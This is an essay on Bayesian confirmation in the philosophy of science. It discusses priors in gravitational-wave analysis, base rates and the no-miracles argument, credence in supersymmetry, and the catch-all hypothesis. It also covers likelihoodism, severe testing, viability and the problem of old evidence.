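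Norton is right that the rules of probability cannot rule out the mischief maker's priors. Those priors may still be worse than other people's, but the case against them must come from elsewhere. Elliott Sober, another critic of the Bayesian approach, wants scientists to base priors on observed frequencies or well-supported theories. For example, a geneticist who gives a child a probability of one half of inheriting a certain pair of genes is relying on Mendel's laws rather than a feeling. Most fundamental theories have no comparable basis for their priors, but some parts of physics have acquired one within a few years.

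### Priors from a catalogue of black holes

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time, and most of those detected so far come from pairs of black holes that spiral into each other and merge. The LIGO observatory first detected one in 2015, and by 2026 the catalogue it shares with the Virgo and KAGRA observatories listed around 390 candidate events. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, use this history to study how physicists treat priors.

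Physicists announced the first detection of gravitational waves in terms of p-values, perhaps partly to avoid arguments about priors. But they found the signal by comparing the data with waves calculated from general relativity, so their analysis still relied on assumptions. The philosopher Jamee Elder has asked whether this makes it circular to count the detection as support for general relativity. She thinks not, because further tests could have produced evidence against the theory. One of them checks whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal give consistent estimates of the masses and spins, and physicists found no conflict.

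Bayesian methods became standard for the next step, working out what kind of merger produced the signal. This means estimating about fifteen numbers, including the masses and spins of the two objects, their distance and position in the sky. In the early years physicists knew little about black hole pairs, so they used ignorance priors, which spread belief roughly evenly over the possible values.

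In 2017 Salvatore Vitale and colleagues repeated such analyses with different priors. They found that the spins and the ratio of the masses affect the shape of the wave less than other properties do, so the data constrain them less and the estimates depend more on the prior. They expected that louder signals would eventually make more conclusions hold up whatever prior one used.

As the catalogue grew, physicists could also improve the priors. They first estimate the masses and spins for each merger separately, then use all the estimates to work out how common different values are, and use that distribution as the prior when they estimate individual mergers again. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayesian inference.

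The choice of prior can change a result. Suppose a signal is twice as probable if the heavier black hole has 50 times the mass of the Sun as if it has 38. Someone who considers only these two masses and thinks them equally likely will give the larger one a probability of 2/3. But if the catalogue shows that black holes of 38 solar masses are ten times as common as those of 50, that probability falls to 1/6. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as for the positive mammogram.

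An event from July 2017, GW170729, shows how large the correction can be. Effective spin measures how far the two objects in a pair spin in the same direction as they orbit. Under the original prior, the analysis excluded an effective spin of zero. When Simona Miller and colleagues reanalysed the event in 2020 with a prior drawn from the population, zero became perfectly possible. They concluded that analysing mergers in isolation under the usual priors consistently exaggerates the size of their effective spins. Maya Fishbach and colleagues did a similar analysis of the masses. With the population prior, the estimate for the heavier black hole became narrower and dropped to about 38 solar masses, according to Linnemann and Wüthrich.

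Telescopes can supply better priors too. In August 2017, astronomers saw light from a merger of two neutron stars and identified the galaxy it came from. This gave them the merger's position and a much better estimate of its distance, which they could then use as priors when analysing the gravitational wave.

Physicists still have to choose what shape the population's distribution may take, and they need a prior for that. They also have to assume that the merger they are studying belongs to the same population as the others. If GW170729 came from some rare process that makes unusually heavy black holes, a prior based on ordinary ones would make the estimate of its mass too low. But physicists can test for such outliers, and no similar check is possible with a single event and an ignorance prior.

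### Large rises from insecure priors

Linnemann and Wüthrich argue from this history that physicists do not count every rise in a theory's probability as confirmation, though the usual Bayesian definition does. They write Δ for the rise, the posterior minus the prior. If the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody has much confidence in the prior, physicists treat even a large Δ only as a reason to investigate further. Once rich data have made the priors secure, even a small Δ can confirm the theory. The more sensitive the posterior is to the prior, the more confidence in the prior is needed for confirmation. Linnemann and Wüthrich use this thesis to criticize claims that laboratory analogues of black holes can confirm how real ones behave.

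This fits the history of GW170729, where the first analysis made a nonzero effective spin much more probable and a better prior removed most of the reason to believe in it. But the thesis seems too strong for simpler hypotheses. If everyone agrees on likelihoods that favor the hypothesis, the evidence raises its probability for every prior strictly between 0 and 1. Uncertainty about the prior then affects only the size of the rise, so it doesn't seem to show that there was no confirmation.

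The hypothesis "the effective spin is above zero" covers a range of values, so how well it predicts the data depends on how a person's prior spreads belief over that range. Changing the prior can therefore change the Bayes factor, and sometimes even which hypothesis it favors. Linnemann and Wüthrich's caution is most convincing for hypotheses of this kind. They present only one case study, and say that readers who doubt that its lessons generalize should treat that generalization as an assumption.

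Dawid's definition is consistent with their view of insecure priors. Under this definition, confirmation is significant only if the evidence leads to substantial posteriors from a wide range of priors. Evidence that gives a theory a high probability only for people who started with one particular prior does not meet this condition.

Linnemann and Wüthrich disagree with Dawid about small rises in probability. In the screening example, the 1% prior for breast cancer comes from the observed rate among the women screened. That makes it as secure as a prior can be, so the 9% posterior is trustworthy, though still low. Linnemann and Wüthrich could call this rise confirmation. For Dawid it is only plain confirmation, because the test is too weak to lift low priors past one half.

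Dawid's definition also requires less knowledge of the prior. Suppose some evidence has a Bayes factor of 1,000, and physicists agree only that the prior is at least 1%. They will all end up at least about 91% sure of the theory. They don't need to know the exact prior, but they need a good reason to think it isn't below 1%. Such a reason is hard to find for a fundamental theory, because there is no catalogue of similar objects to which it belongs.

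### The no-miracles argument and base rates

One might try to treat theories themselves as a population. This idea comes up in the debate over the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd developed to defend scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. They argued that if a theory that makes many accurate predictions were badly wrong, its success would be a miracle, so the theory is probably approximately true.

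Colin Howson objected that this commits the base-rate fallacy, and P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender raised a similar objection. Someone who concludes from the positive mammogram that the woman probably has cancer commits this fallacy by ignoring how rare the disease is. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* describes a similar test. When people in psychological studies are asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, their most common answer is 95%, which would be right only if half the population had it. Similarly, even if a false theory is very unlikely to succeed, most successful theories could still be false if almost all theories are false.

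Leah Henderson rejects the comparison in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy* (2017). In a screening programme, doctors can treat a patient as a random member of the population, which makes the base rate relevant. Henderson points out that nobody can assume that the theories in the argument are a random sample from all theories. If that is right, the realist has not committed the fallacy but still needs a prior for the theory.

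Dawid and Hartmann (2018), in *The no miracles argument without the base rate fallacy*, offer a way to get information about the base rate that Howson says is missing. They distinguish two versions of the no miracles argument. They say Howson's objection applies to the version that considers a single successful theory, but not to the version that also considers how often theories in the same field of research succeed, which they think is closer to what Putnam and Boyd had in mind. The second version uses the observed success rate as evidence about the base rate.

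A short calculation shows why. Let s be the share of theories in a field that turn out to be successful, and let b be the probability that a false theory succeeds. False theories that succeed make up at most a share b of all theories. Among the successful theories, the share of false ones is therefore at most b/s, which gives

P(true | successful) ≥ 1 − b/s

A successful theory is more likely to be true than false whenever s is more than twice b. The table takes b to be 5% and assumes that true theories always succeed.

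| Share of theories that succeed | Share that must be true | Probability that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 53% |
| 30% | 26% | 88% |
| 60% | 58% | 96% |

Howson's worry corresponds to the top row. If hardly any theories were true, successful theories would be almost as rare as false theories that succeed by luck. If 30% of the theories in a field succeed and b really is 5%, the base rate cannot be that low. Doctors could reason in the same way about mammograms. If 30% of the women screened tested positive instead of about 10%, doctors would conclude that roughly a quarter of the women had cancer, and almost four out of five positive results would then be correct.

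The weak point is b, the rate at which false theories succeed. Doctors can measure how often a test gives a false alarm, but every list we have of theories known to be false was drawn up partly by looking at which ones failed. A critic of realism can say that scientists are good at producing theories that succeed without being true. If 30% of false theories succeed, we would expect a success rate of 30% even if no theory were true. The observed rate also depends on which theories one counts as part of the field, and on whether one includes forgotten proposals that nobody tested.

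Dawid and Hartmann's argument answers the charge that realists must ignore base rates. It also gives the kind of reason that significant confirmation needs, since a good track record can rule out very low priors for new theories in the same field. But the realist now makes an assumption about the probability that a false theory succeeds, instead of the probability that a theory is true. That may be progress, because people who disagree about the probability of truth may find it easier to agree about the probability of false success, though a convinced anti-realist will disagree about both.

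### Belief in supersymmetry

Dawid has also tried using a field's track record to assess a real and contested theory, supersymmetry. This is the hypothesis that every known type of particle has a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. From the late 1980s, many physicists expected to find these partners at energies not far above those colliders had already reached. The Large Hadron Collider has not found any, and confidence in the idea has dropped sharply.

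Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, ask whether the earlier confidence was reasonable and how far it should have dropped. On their account, the priors for a new theory should reflect how successful earlier theories in the field have been, and a person should not give two theories very different priors without a reason. Within these limits, they compare optimists and pessimists about physicists' ability to find successful theories.

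They then update on the evidence step by step. Several observations were more probable if supersymmetry was right. If the partner particles exist, the strengths of three of the fundamental forces come very close to a common value when extrapolated to very high energies. Supersymmetry also offers a candidate for dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together, and it predicted a fairly light Higgs particle before anyone had measured its mass.

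According to their model, optimists had very substantial confidence in supersymmetry before the collider started, and the failure to find it should lower that confidence only moderately. Even strong pessimists, if their pessimism was defensible, should have taken the idea seriously beforehand, and their confidence should hardly have changed since.

The drop is modest because much of the evidence for supersymmetry fits partner particles that are too heavy for the collider to find. The measured mass of the Higgs particle, for example, allows some of them to be hundreds of times heavier than anything the collider can produce. Suppose an optimist was 80% sure of supersymmetry and thought the collider had an even chance of finding the particles if the theory was right. Finding nothing has a Bayes factor of one half, so her confidence should fall to 67%. Someone who had been sure that the collider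 would find the particles if they existed would have to give up the theory.

The model makes it easier to see where physicists disagree. A physicist who thinks the posteriors are too high can argue that even the pessimist's prior is too high, or that the partner particles should have been lighter. She can also question the rule that the field's past successes should raise the prior. Some physicists have taken the disappointment over supersymmetry as a reason to trust theoretical arguments less in general. For them, the search has lowered the prior of both this theory and the next one that rests on similar arguments.

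## Choosing between theories: relative or absolute probabilities

One can compare a theory's probability with the theory's prior probability, which is all that plain confirmation requires, or with the probabilities of rival theories. Neither comparison requires saying how high the probability is, but Dawid thinks that anyone who argues for an untested theory has to say something about that too.

The two comparisons can disagree. In the invented examples below, two theories start level, and "neither" is the possibility that both are wrong.

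| Evidence | Theory A | Theory B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result X | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.20 |
| Result Y | 0.30 to 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.02 | 0.40 to 0.78 |

Result X doubles the probability of theory A but leaves it a third as probable as theory B. Result Y makes theory A less probable than before but ten times as probable as theory B. After either result, theory A is probably wrong.

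### The argument from acceptance

The case for absolute probabilities runs roughly as follows, though Dawid does not set it out in steps:

1. Accepting a theory means relying on predictions of it that nobody has tested.
2. It is reasonable to rely on them only if the theory is probably right.
3. Evidence can plainly confirm a theory and still leave its probability as low as one likes.
4. Plain confirmation alone therefore does not justify accepting a theory.

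The claim about low probabilities follows from Bayes' theorem, since even strong evidence leaves a theory improbable if its prior was low enough.

Whether accepting a theory means relying on it depends on what "accepting" means. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate" (quoted in McCain and Poston 2024, *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*). That belief is enough for the argument, because an empirically adequate theory is also right about observations that nobody has made yet. But the argument doesn't apply to accepting a theory as a working hypothesis, which people can sensibly do even when they think the theory improbable.

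The premise that reliance requires a probable theory needs some qualification. Engineers rely on Newton's mechanics, which is false, so "right" has to mean right about the predictions in question. A prediction can also be more probable than any theory that implies it. If three incompatible theories each have a probability of 0.3 and all imply that a comet will return next year, its return has a probability of at least 0.9, so an astronomer can book telescope time without accepting any of the three.

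Whether to act on a hypothesis also depends on the stakes. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, imagines a patient who tests positive for a skin disease that one person in 10,000 has. The test is positive for 95% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, so the probability that she is ill is only about 0.2%. Her doctor might still prescribe a harmless medicine, though not a dangerous one. The doctor can therefore act on an improbable hypothesis without expecting the patient to be ill. But a physicist who accepts a theory expects its predictions to hold, and that expectation requires a fairly high probability that they will.

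### Salmon's comparison of rivals

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, held that scientists choose between theories, never judging one in isolation, and that they don't abandon an old theory until a rival is available. Salmon agreed, and in 1990 he used this idea to avoid a difficulty in applying Bayes' theorem.

The theorem needs a list of hypotheses that covers every possibility, so after listing the theories she takes seriously, a scientist has to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories proposed so far is right. She then needs the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. Salmon considered this hopeless, because the catch-all includes theories that nobody has thought of yet, and she would have to guess the future history of science to estimate how well they predict the evidence.

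His solution was to write out Bayes' theorem for two rival theories and divide one equation by the other. The catch-all affects only P(E), which is the same in both equations and cancels:

P(T1|E) / P(T2|E) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(E|T1) / P(E|T2)]

A scientist who prefers T1 should switch to T2 if the evidence favours T2 over T1 by a larger factor than she previously favoured T1 over T2. Evidence that both theories entail cannot change her preference.

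Salmon's example is the dispute over how the planets move. Galileo saw Venus go through a broad range of phases, as Copernicus's system required and Ptolemy's ruled out. But if the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year, and no astronomer could detect any shift. Copernicans had to suppose that the stars were almost unimaginably far away, which seemed implausible at the time. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles a stationary Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, fitted both observations without that assumption. Salmon thinks Tycho's system was clearly the best theory available until Newton, even though it was false.

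Salmon acknowledged that his formulas "furnish only comparative evaluations". Suppose that a physicist gives T1 a probability of 0.06, T2 a probability of 0.02, and the catch-all the remaining 0.92. T1 is three times as probable as T2, but the odds against it are almost 16 to 1. If she relies on T1's untested predictions because it is more probable than T2, she is relying on a theory she thinks is very probably false.

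Nineteenth-century optics came close to this. David Brewster, a leading student of optics, freely admitted in 1831 that the wave theory of light explained far more than the particle theory, but he still thought the wave theory false. One of his reasons was that some gases block light of one precise wavelength but let through light of almost the same wavelength. He could not imagine how this would happen if light were waves in an elastic medium, and the particle theory he preferred could not explain it either. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong. The dark lines that Brewster had discovered in sunlight later helped to overthrow classical physics.

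A ranking also gives us less information than we often want. Dawid points out that knowing a comet impact very probably killed the dinosaurs is valuable, even if nobody ever settles the matter. Someone who knows only that a comet is a more probable cause than a volcano might still think both explanations are probably wrong.

### How probable is "something else"?

Statisticians were arguing about the catch-all decades ago. *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, reproduces a discussion published in 1962. George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage answered that one can always complete the list with "something else", which will usually have a very small probability. Barnard then asked what the probability is that a penny lands heads, given "something else".

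Dennis Lindley thought this was a distraction. He said that a posterior probability holds on the assumption that nothing new turns up, and he was happy to set aside a probability of ε for new hypotheses. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1 and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

The physicist's two theories illustrate Barnard's point. If one of them is right, the probability that it is T1 is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. The absolute probability of T1 is 0.75 times the probability that the catch-all is false.

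| Probability of the catch-all | Probability of T1 | Probability of T2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Salmon's ratio is 3 in every row, but T1 is more probable than not only if the catch-all has a probability below one third.

Savage's approach works well for some questions. He considered someone who measures the melting point of californium. Measuring it presupposes that californium melts, although it might turn directly into a gas or soften gradually like glass. The scientist can work out a posterior for the melting point, supposing there is one, without deciding how probable those alternatives are. Savage added that this is workable only if one can say in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. A chemist can usually say that about a metal, but a physicist working on quantum gravity may not be able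 to, and then almost everything depends on which row of the table applies to her.

### The best of a bad lot

A version of this problem arises in inference to the best explanation, where people infer that a hypothesis is true because it explains the facts better than any other. Van Fraassen objected that the best explanation anyone has proposed may be "the best of a bad lot". Norton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, splits the inference into two steps. Scientists first find that one hypothesis does better than its competitors, and then they treat it as established. Van Fraassen's objection is to the second step.

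A natural remedy is to require that the best explanation also be good enough. In *Explanatory Consolidation*, Dellsén considers requiring a minimum of simplicity, scope and other virtues, but finds this unworkable. We can easily see that one model of the solar system is simpler than another, but nobody has defined how simple a model is in absolute terms. Lipton argued that we can judge explanations without comparing them, but according to Dellsén, he never explained how.

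Dellsén proposes that an explanation becomes good enough gradually, as evidence accumulates and attempts to formulate a better one fail. This fits the history of the wave theory of light, which physicists were slow to accept even after they agreed it explained more than its rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only to people with certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so they can make it only late in an inquiry.

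Both proposals let scientists go beyond a ranking, but they require information about explanations other than those already compared, so they do not show that the comparison alone was enough. In Bayesian terms, the additional information bears on the probability of the catch-all.

### Evidence without belief

Likelihoodists avoid the catch-all by not assigning probabilities to theories. According to their central principle, the law of likelihood, evidence E supports hypothesis A over hypothesis B if and only if P(E|A) is greater than P(E|B), and the ratio of these probabilities measures how strongly. The statistician Richard Royall separated the question of what the evidence supports from the questions of what to believe and what to do, and the law of likelihood applies only to the first.

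Royall holds that strong evidence doesn't have to produce belief. Mayo discusses one of his examples in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). Someone shuffles a deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. This draw was certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, but had a probability of only 1/52 if the deck is ordinary. The draw thus favours the trick deck by a factor of 52, yet nobody would conclude that the deck is a trick one.

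Elliott Sober wants priors to rest on empirical evidence, and he thinks that deep scientific theories have no priors of this kind. If God had picked the true theories by drawing balls from an urn, we could base the priors on the urn's contents, but nobody thinks theories become true this way. Tokhadze quotes Sober's advice to "change the subject" in such cases, from what to believe to how the evidence bears on the theories. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, Greg Gandenberger objects that a method that gives no guidance for belief or action cannot replace the methods scientists use now.

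Tokhadze adapts a counterexample from Gandenberger to the proposal that we believe A over B whenever the evidence favours A by more than some chosen factor. A machine holds ten numbered tickets and selects some of them, either by deciding at random whether to take each ticket or by following a fixed rule that always takes the same ones. On the first run it takes tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. There are 1,024 possible selections, so the result favours the rule "always take 0, 4, 6 and 8" over chance by a factor of 1,024. But any other selection would have favoured some rule over chance by just as much.

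Priors explain this result. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% probability that the machine follows a fixed rule, spread evenly over the 1,024 possible rules. The first run raises the probability of the rule "always take 0, 4, 6 and 8" from about 0.001% to 1%. It also eliminates every other fixed rule, so the total probability of a fixed rule stays at 1%. If the machine takes the same four tickets again, the probability of the remaining rule rises to 91%.

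Tokhadze replies that the number need not be the same in every case. For the machine, one could set the required factor above 1,024 but below about a million, and a second identical run would then settle the matter. But to know that this range is sensible, one needs some idea of how improbable each rule was initially. Tokhadze accepts this and turns to Salmon's ratio. He thinks scientists can often judge two theories about equally plausible without knowing how probable either one is, for instance because the theories are equally simple and have predicted other facts equally well.

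Tokhadze's example is a brain-scanning study by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save five. The scans showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered pushing someone. This result favours the hypothesis that emotion explains the difference over the hypothesis that people apply a single moral rule to both cases. It can make the emotional explanation the more probable of the two, even if nobody can say how probable it is. Tokhadze concedes that some other hypothesis may predict the scans far better than either.

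So likelihoodists do not dispute the conclusion of the argument from acceptance. They hold that evidence can strongly support a theory without making it believable, and most of them would claim no more than that. Mayo thinks that even their claim about evidence is too weak, since a likelihood ratio can favour one hypothesis over another when there is no good evidence for either.

### Bold theories and safe ones

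Popper thought it was a mistake to look for probable theories. The more a theory implies about the world, the more ways it can be wrong. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) retells the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of two weather forecasts. One is for rain in Turin on three days next month, and the other is for rain there on the third, fourth and seventh. There are 4,060 ways to choose three days from thirty, and the more specific forecast allows only one. It can't be more probable than the vaguer forecast, but it is far more useful, and its success would be far more impressive.

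Popper's point refutes the advice to choose whichever theory is most probable. Someone who followed that advice would forecast only that it will either rain or not. But under the argument from acceptance, a theory has to be probable enough, not the most probable, and an informative theory can meet that requirement. If the specific forecast has a probability of 0.95, the vaguer one must have at least 0.95, but both can be high.

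McCain and Poston make a similar point about everyday beliefs. If you find the leftover pizza gone and infer that your roommate ate it, it becomes slightly less probable that all your beliefs are true. The same happens whenever you add a belief you are not certain of, but nobody concludes that we should stop forming beliefs. They also note that scientists usually replace theories instead of merely adding to them. Popper's rule applies to a theory and something it entails, so it cannot show which of two conflicting theories is more probable.

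There is still something to be said for rewarding informative theories. Huber (2005), in *What Is the Point of Confirmation?*, asks why anyone should prefer well-confirmed theories to others. Absolute confirmation leads to true theories in the long run, with the qualifications that apply to the convergence theorems. To find a purpose for incremental confirmation, Huber rewrites the difference measure:

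P(H|E) − P(H) = P(H|E) + P(not-H) − 1

Huber uses P(H|E) to measure how plausible a theory is, and P(not-H), the prior probability that it is false, to measure how informative it is. The difference measure gives both equal weight. This suggests that incremental confirmation should lead scientists to the most informative of the true theories, but Huber shows that it does not always do so.

Suppose a bold theory's probability rises from 0.03 to 0.06 and a cautious theory's rises from 0.94 to 0.96. The difference measure gives the bold theory 0.03 and the cautious one 0.02, so the theory that is almost certainly false scores higher. That may be a good reason to find the bold theory more interesting, but not to rely on its predictions, for which only plausibility counts. In *How About Bust?*, the philosopher Larry Laudan (1997) complained that both Bayesians and their critics neglect how much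 a theory explains. He is right that this matters to scientists, but a theory that would explain a great deal if it were true may still be false.

### The lottery paradox

If reliance requires a high probability, the lottery paradox is a problem for the rule of accepting every statement whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.99, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so under this rule a person should accept that it will lose. If she may combine the statements she accepts, she should also accept that every ticket will lose, even though she knows that one will win. A higher threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises with a large enough lottery.

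The paradox is a problem for the view that a high probability is sufficient for acceptance. The argument from acceptance claims only that it is necessary, but the related preface paradox is a problem for that claim too. An author believes each statement in her book, yet admits in the preface that the book must contain errors. If the book makes 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are right is only 0.37, so on this view she can accept each claim but not all of them together.

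The usual solution is to give up the rule that people may combine whatever they accept. This is sensible for a physicist in any case, because if she relies on ten independent theories, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that none of them will fail is only about 0.35. Hannes Leitgeb has instead proposed letting the threshold vary with the context, which makes it even harder to say in general which probabilities count as "substantial" in Dawid's sense.

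McCain and Poston argue that people should also care about how much evidence supports a probability. Someone who picks up an ordinary-looking die will say there is a 5/6 probability that the next roll won't be a one. After a million rolls, a sixth of them ones, she will still say 5/6, but she will have much better grounds for it. Dawid's requirement of a wide range of priors captures some of this, because a million rolls would bring almost anyone close to 5/6, whatever they thought of the die before.

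### Severe tests instead of high probabilities

Mayo rejects judging theories by their probability. In *Statistical “reforms” without philosophy are blind* (2015), she distinguishes assigning probabilities to hypotheses from assessing how severely they have been tested. A claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well had it been false. The probabilities describe how the test performs, so no prior is needed.

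In one of her examples, as van Dongen and colleagues present it, a water plant has had an accident. Its cooling system discharges water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit when it works properly, and 153 degrees would be an emergency. Engineers take 100 measurements, which average 152 degrees. Across repeated samples, this average would have a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the true mean were 150 or lower, more than 97% of samples would average below 152, so the claim that the water is above 150 has passed a severe test. But if the true mean were 153, there would be a 16% chance of an average of 152 or lower. The claim that the water is above 153 therefore has a severity of only 0.16, and the engineers have no good evidence of an emergency.

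Critics reply that a claim can pass a severe test and still be very improbable. *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat*, another of Mayo's posts, discusses a student called Isaac who gets very high scores on a set of tests. Almost everyone who is ready for college scores this well, compared with 5% of those who are not. But Isaac comes from Fewready Town, where one student in 1,000 is ready, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that he is ready is about 2%.

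Mayo objects that the rate in the town is a fact about randomly chosen students, not about Isaac. The same scores would count as good evidence if he came from a town with a higher rate, and she asks whether this amounts to reverse discrimination. She thinks we should ask how well the tests have probed Isaac's abilities, which doesn't depend on the other students in his town.

A college that relied on the tests alone would make many mistakes, because most of the students from Fewready Town who passed would be unready, just as most women with a positive mammogram are healthy. If the college knows nothing else about Isaac, it has no reason to think he is an exception. When a claim was very improbable to begin with, passing a severe test is not enough to justify relying on it.

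Mayo's objection has more force for fundamental theories, because nobody can say what population they come from. But the catch-all makes severity hard to assess for these theories, because to know whether a theory would probably have failed a test if it were false, one has to consider all the ways it could be false. For the water, these are just other temperatures, but for general relativity they include theories nobody has thought of, some of which would have passed every test so far.

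Van Dongen and colleagues argue that the severity of a test depends on the alternatives even in simple cases. Suppose someone claims that 90% of swans are white. A single white swan is enough to rule out the alternative that all swans are black, but it takes a large sample to decide against the alternative that fewer than 80% are white. They also complain that Mayo's definition doesn't require a theory to make specific predictions, which Popper considered essential.

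Their own account measures severity by the strength of the Bayes factor expected before an experiment. Specific predictions increase severity. Suppose a measurement has ten possible results, all equally probable if a theory is false. A theory that predicts one result gains a Bayes factor of 10 if that result occurs, while a theory that treats five results as equally probable and rules out the rest gains a factor of only 2 if one of the five occurs. A result that a theory rules out refutes it.

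On this account, a severe test is a good way to get a large Bayes factor, but whether the theory becomes probable still depends on its prior, as it does for Isaac. Severe tests can therefore provide significant confirmation, but they are not a substitute for it.

### Truth and viability

The argument from acceptance requires a theory to be probably right. If "right" means true, some of the best theories in physics could never meet that requirement. Quantum field theories make extremely successful predictions from the first few terms of an infinite series, but physicists strongly suspect that the series does not converge to a definite answer. The standard model of particle physics leaves out gravity, and physicists regard it as an effective theory, one that works up to some energy and approximates a deeper theory they have not yet established.

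Dawid argues that theories of this kind are strictly speaking inconsistent, so the probability that they are true should be zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. People who assign a probability above zero may still disagree widely for philosophical reasons. A realist might be 90% sure that a well-tested theory is true, while an anti-realist who expects exactly the same experimental results gives it one chance in a million. Such disagreement does little harm when Bayesians ask only whether evidence raises the probability, but it leaves them no hope of agreeing on how high the probability is.

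Dawid therefore replaces truth with viability. A theory is viable in a regime if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect there. In particle physics, the regime might be all experiments up to a certain energy. A physicist can be sure that the standard model is not the final truth and still think it very probably viable at the energies of the next collider.

Every probability of viability therefore has to be stated for a particular regime. A theory that is viable up to a high energy is also viable up to any lower one, so its probability of viability cannot rise as the regime grows. A realist and an anti-realist can agree on these probabilities, and experiments inside the regime can show that they were too high.

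The change also helps with a gap in the convergence theorems. Huber notes that Gaifman and Snir's theorem applies to theories stated in the same vocabulary as the data. It does not guarantee that opinions converge on the truth about things not described in that vocabulary, such as strings. He adds that this problem disappears if the aim is only to find theories that fit all the observations.

The drawback is that we can't infer whether a theory's unobservable objects exist from a high probability that the theory is viable. Someone could know how likely string theory's predictions are to be correct and still not know whether the world consists of strings. Many physicists would regard this as a loss, though van Fraassen would not.

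The choice of regime can also make the claim trivial. As Dawid recognizes, a theory that makes no predictions in a regime is automatically viable there. Defenders of string theory who call it probably viable must therefore mean a regime where it makes predictions, which may lie at energies far beyond the reach of any existing collider. Dawid accepts that the theory is not yet understood well enough to yield specific predictions, but assumes that it eventually will be.

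Finally, viability is not always enough to choose between theories. Two incompatible theories cannot both be true, so their probabilities of truth cannot add up to more than 1, but both can be viable. Newton's mechanics and general relativity make predictions about cannonballs that differ by less than a gunner could measure, so a physicist can be almost certain that each is viable for that purpose. Both theories then pass a threshold of one half, and Salmon's comparison does not apply, because it assumes that at most one of them is right. This is harmless for cannonballs, because she can use either theory. To choose between them, she has to widen the regime until their predictions differ measurably, for example by including the orbit of Mercury, where Newton's theory fails.

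## What small increases are good for

A rise in probability that leaves a theory improbable doesn't justify relying on the theory, but it might still be useful for something else. Brössel and Huber disagree, arguing that Bayesians have no use for the concept of confirmation at all, whether the rise is small or large.

### The circularity argument

When NASA announces that data from a probe confirm the existence of water on the Moon, people take this as a reason to believe that there is water there. Hempel also hoped that a theory of confirmation would help set standards for rational belief. Brössel and Huber reply that the Bayesian definition can't do this, because it starts from degrees of belief. To find out whether E confirms H, a person has to compare P(H|E) with P(H). If she knows both, she already knows how strongly to believe H before and after learning E. This is true whether the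 numbers are the credences she has or the ones she ought to have.

In the eclipse example, the astronomer raises her credence in general relativity from 0.2 to 0.5 by conditionalizing. She may add that the eclipse confirmed the theory, but saying so doesn't change her credence.

Some philosophers avoid the circle by postulating an evidential probability, which measures how well evidence supports a hypothesis regardless of what anyone believes. Brössel and Huber object that nobody has explained how to find out its values, and they compare the move to a deus ex machina.

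Confirmation might instead help scientists choose experiments. A good experiment would change their minds a lot on average. To estimate how much, they could work out how far each possible result would confirm or disconfirm the hypothesis, then average these changes, weighted by the probability of each result. The average has to ignore the direction of the changes. Otherwise it would always be zero, because nobody can rationally expect evidence to raise or lower her credence on average. For example, a mammogram has about a 10% chance of raising a woman's probability of cancer by 8 percentage points and a 90% chance of lowering it by 0.9 points. Weighted by their chances, these changes cancel out, but their average size is about 1.6 points.

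Brössel and Huber accept that a measure of confirmation could guide the choice of experiments. But they think Bayesians have ruled out this use by insisting that already known facts can confirm a theory.

### The problem of old evidence

If everyone is already certain of some evidence, it can't raise a theory's probability. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this conflicts with scientific practice. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for about half a century when Einstein explained it in 1915, so by the Bayesian definition it did not confirm general relativity. Yet Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, cites historical surveys suggesting that scientists considered the anomaly the most important evidence for the theory. Fleisher's dynamic problem is how Einstein's confidence could rise in 1915, when he had long known about the anomaly.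 Fleisher's static problem is why physicists still count Mercury's orbit as evidence, when they have known both the orbit and its explanation for a century.

Daniel Garber gave the reply that Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory entails the anomaly. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, explain that Garber has to relax the usual rules, which give every logical truth a probability of 1, so that someone can be uncertain about what a theory entails. He also proved only that such a discovery can raise a theory's probability, not that it will.

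Richard Jeffrey tried to fill this gap with further assumptions. One was that learning that a theory makes a definite prediction about the evidence never lowers the theory's probability, even before we know whether the prediction is right. Eva and Hartmann follow Jan Sprenger in rejecting this assumption, because a precise prediction makes a theory more worth testing but not more likely to be true.

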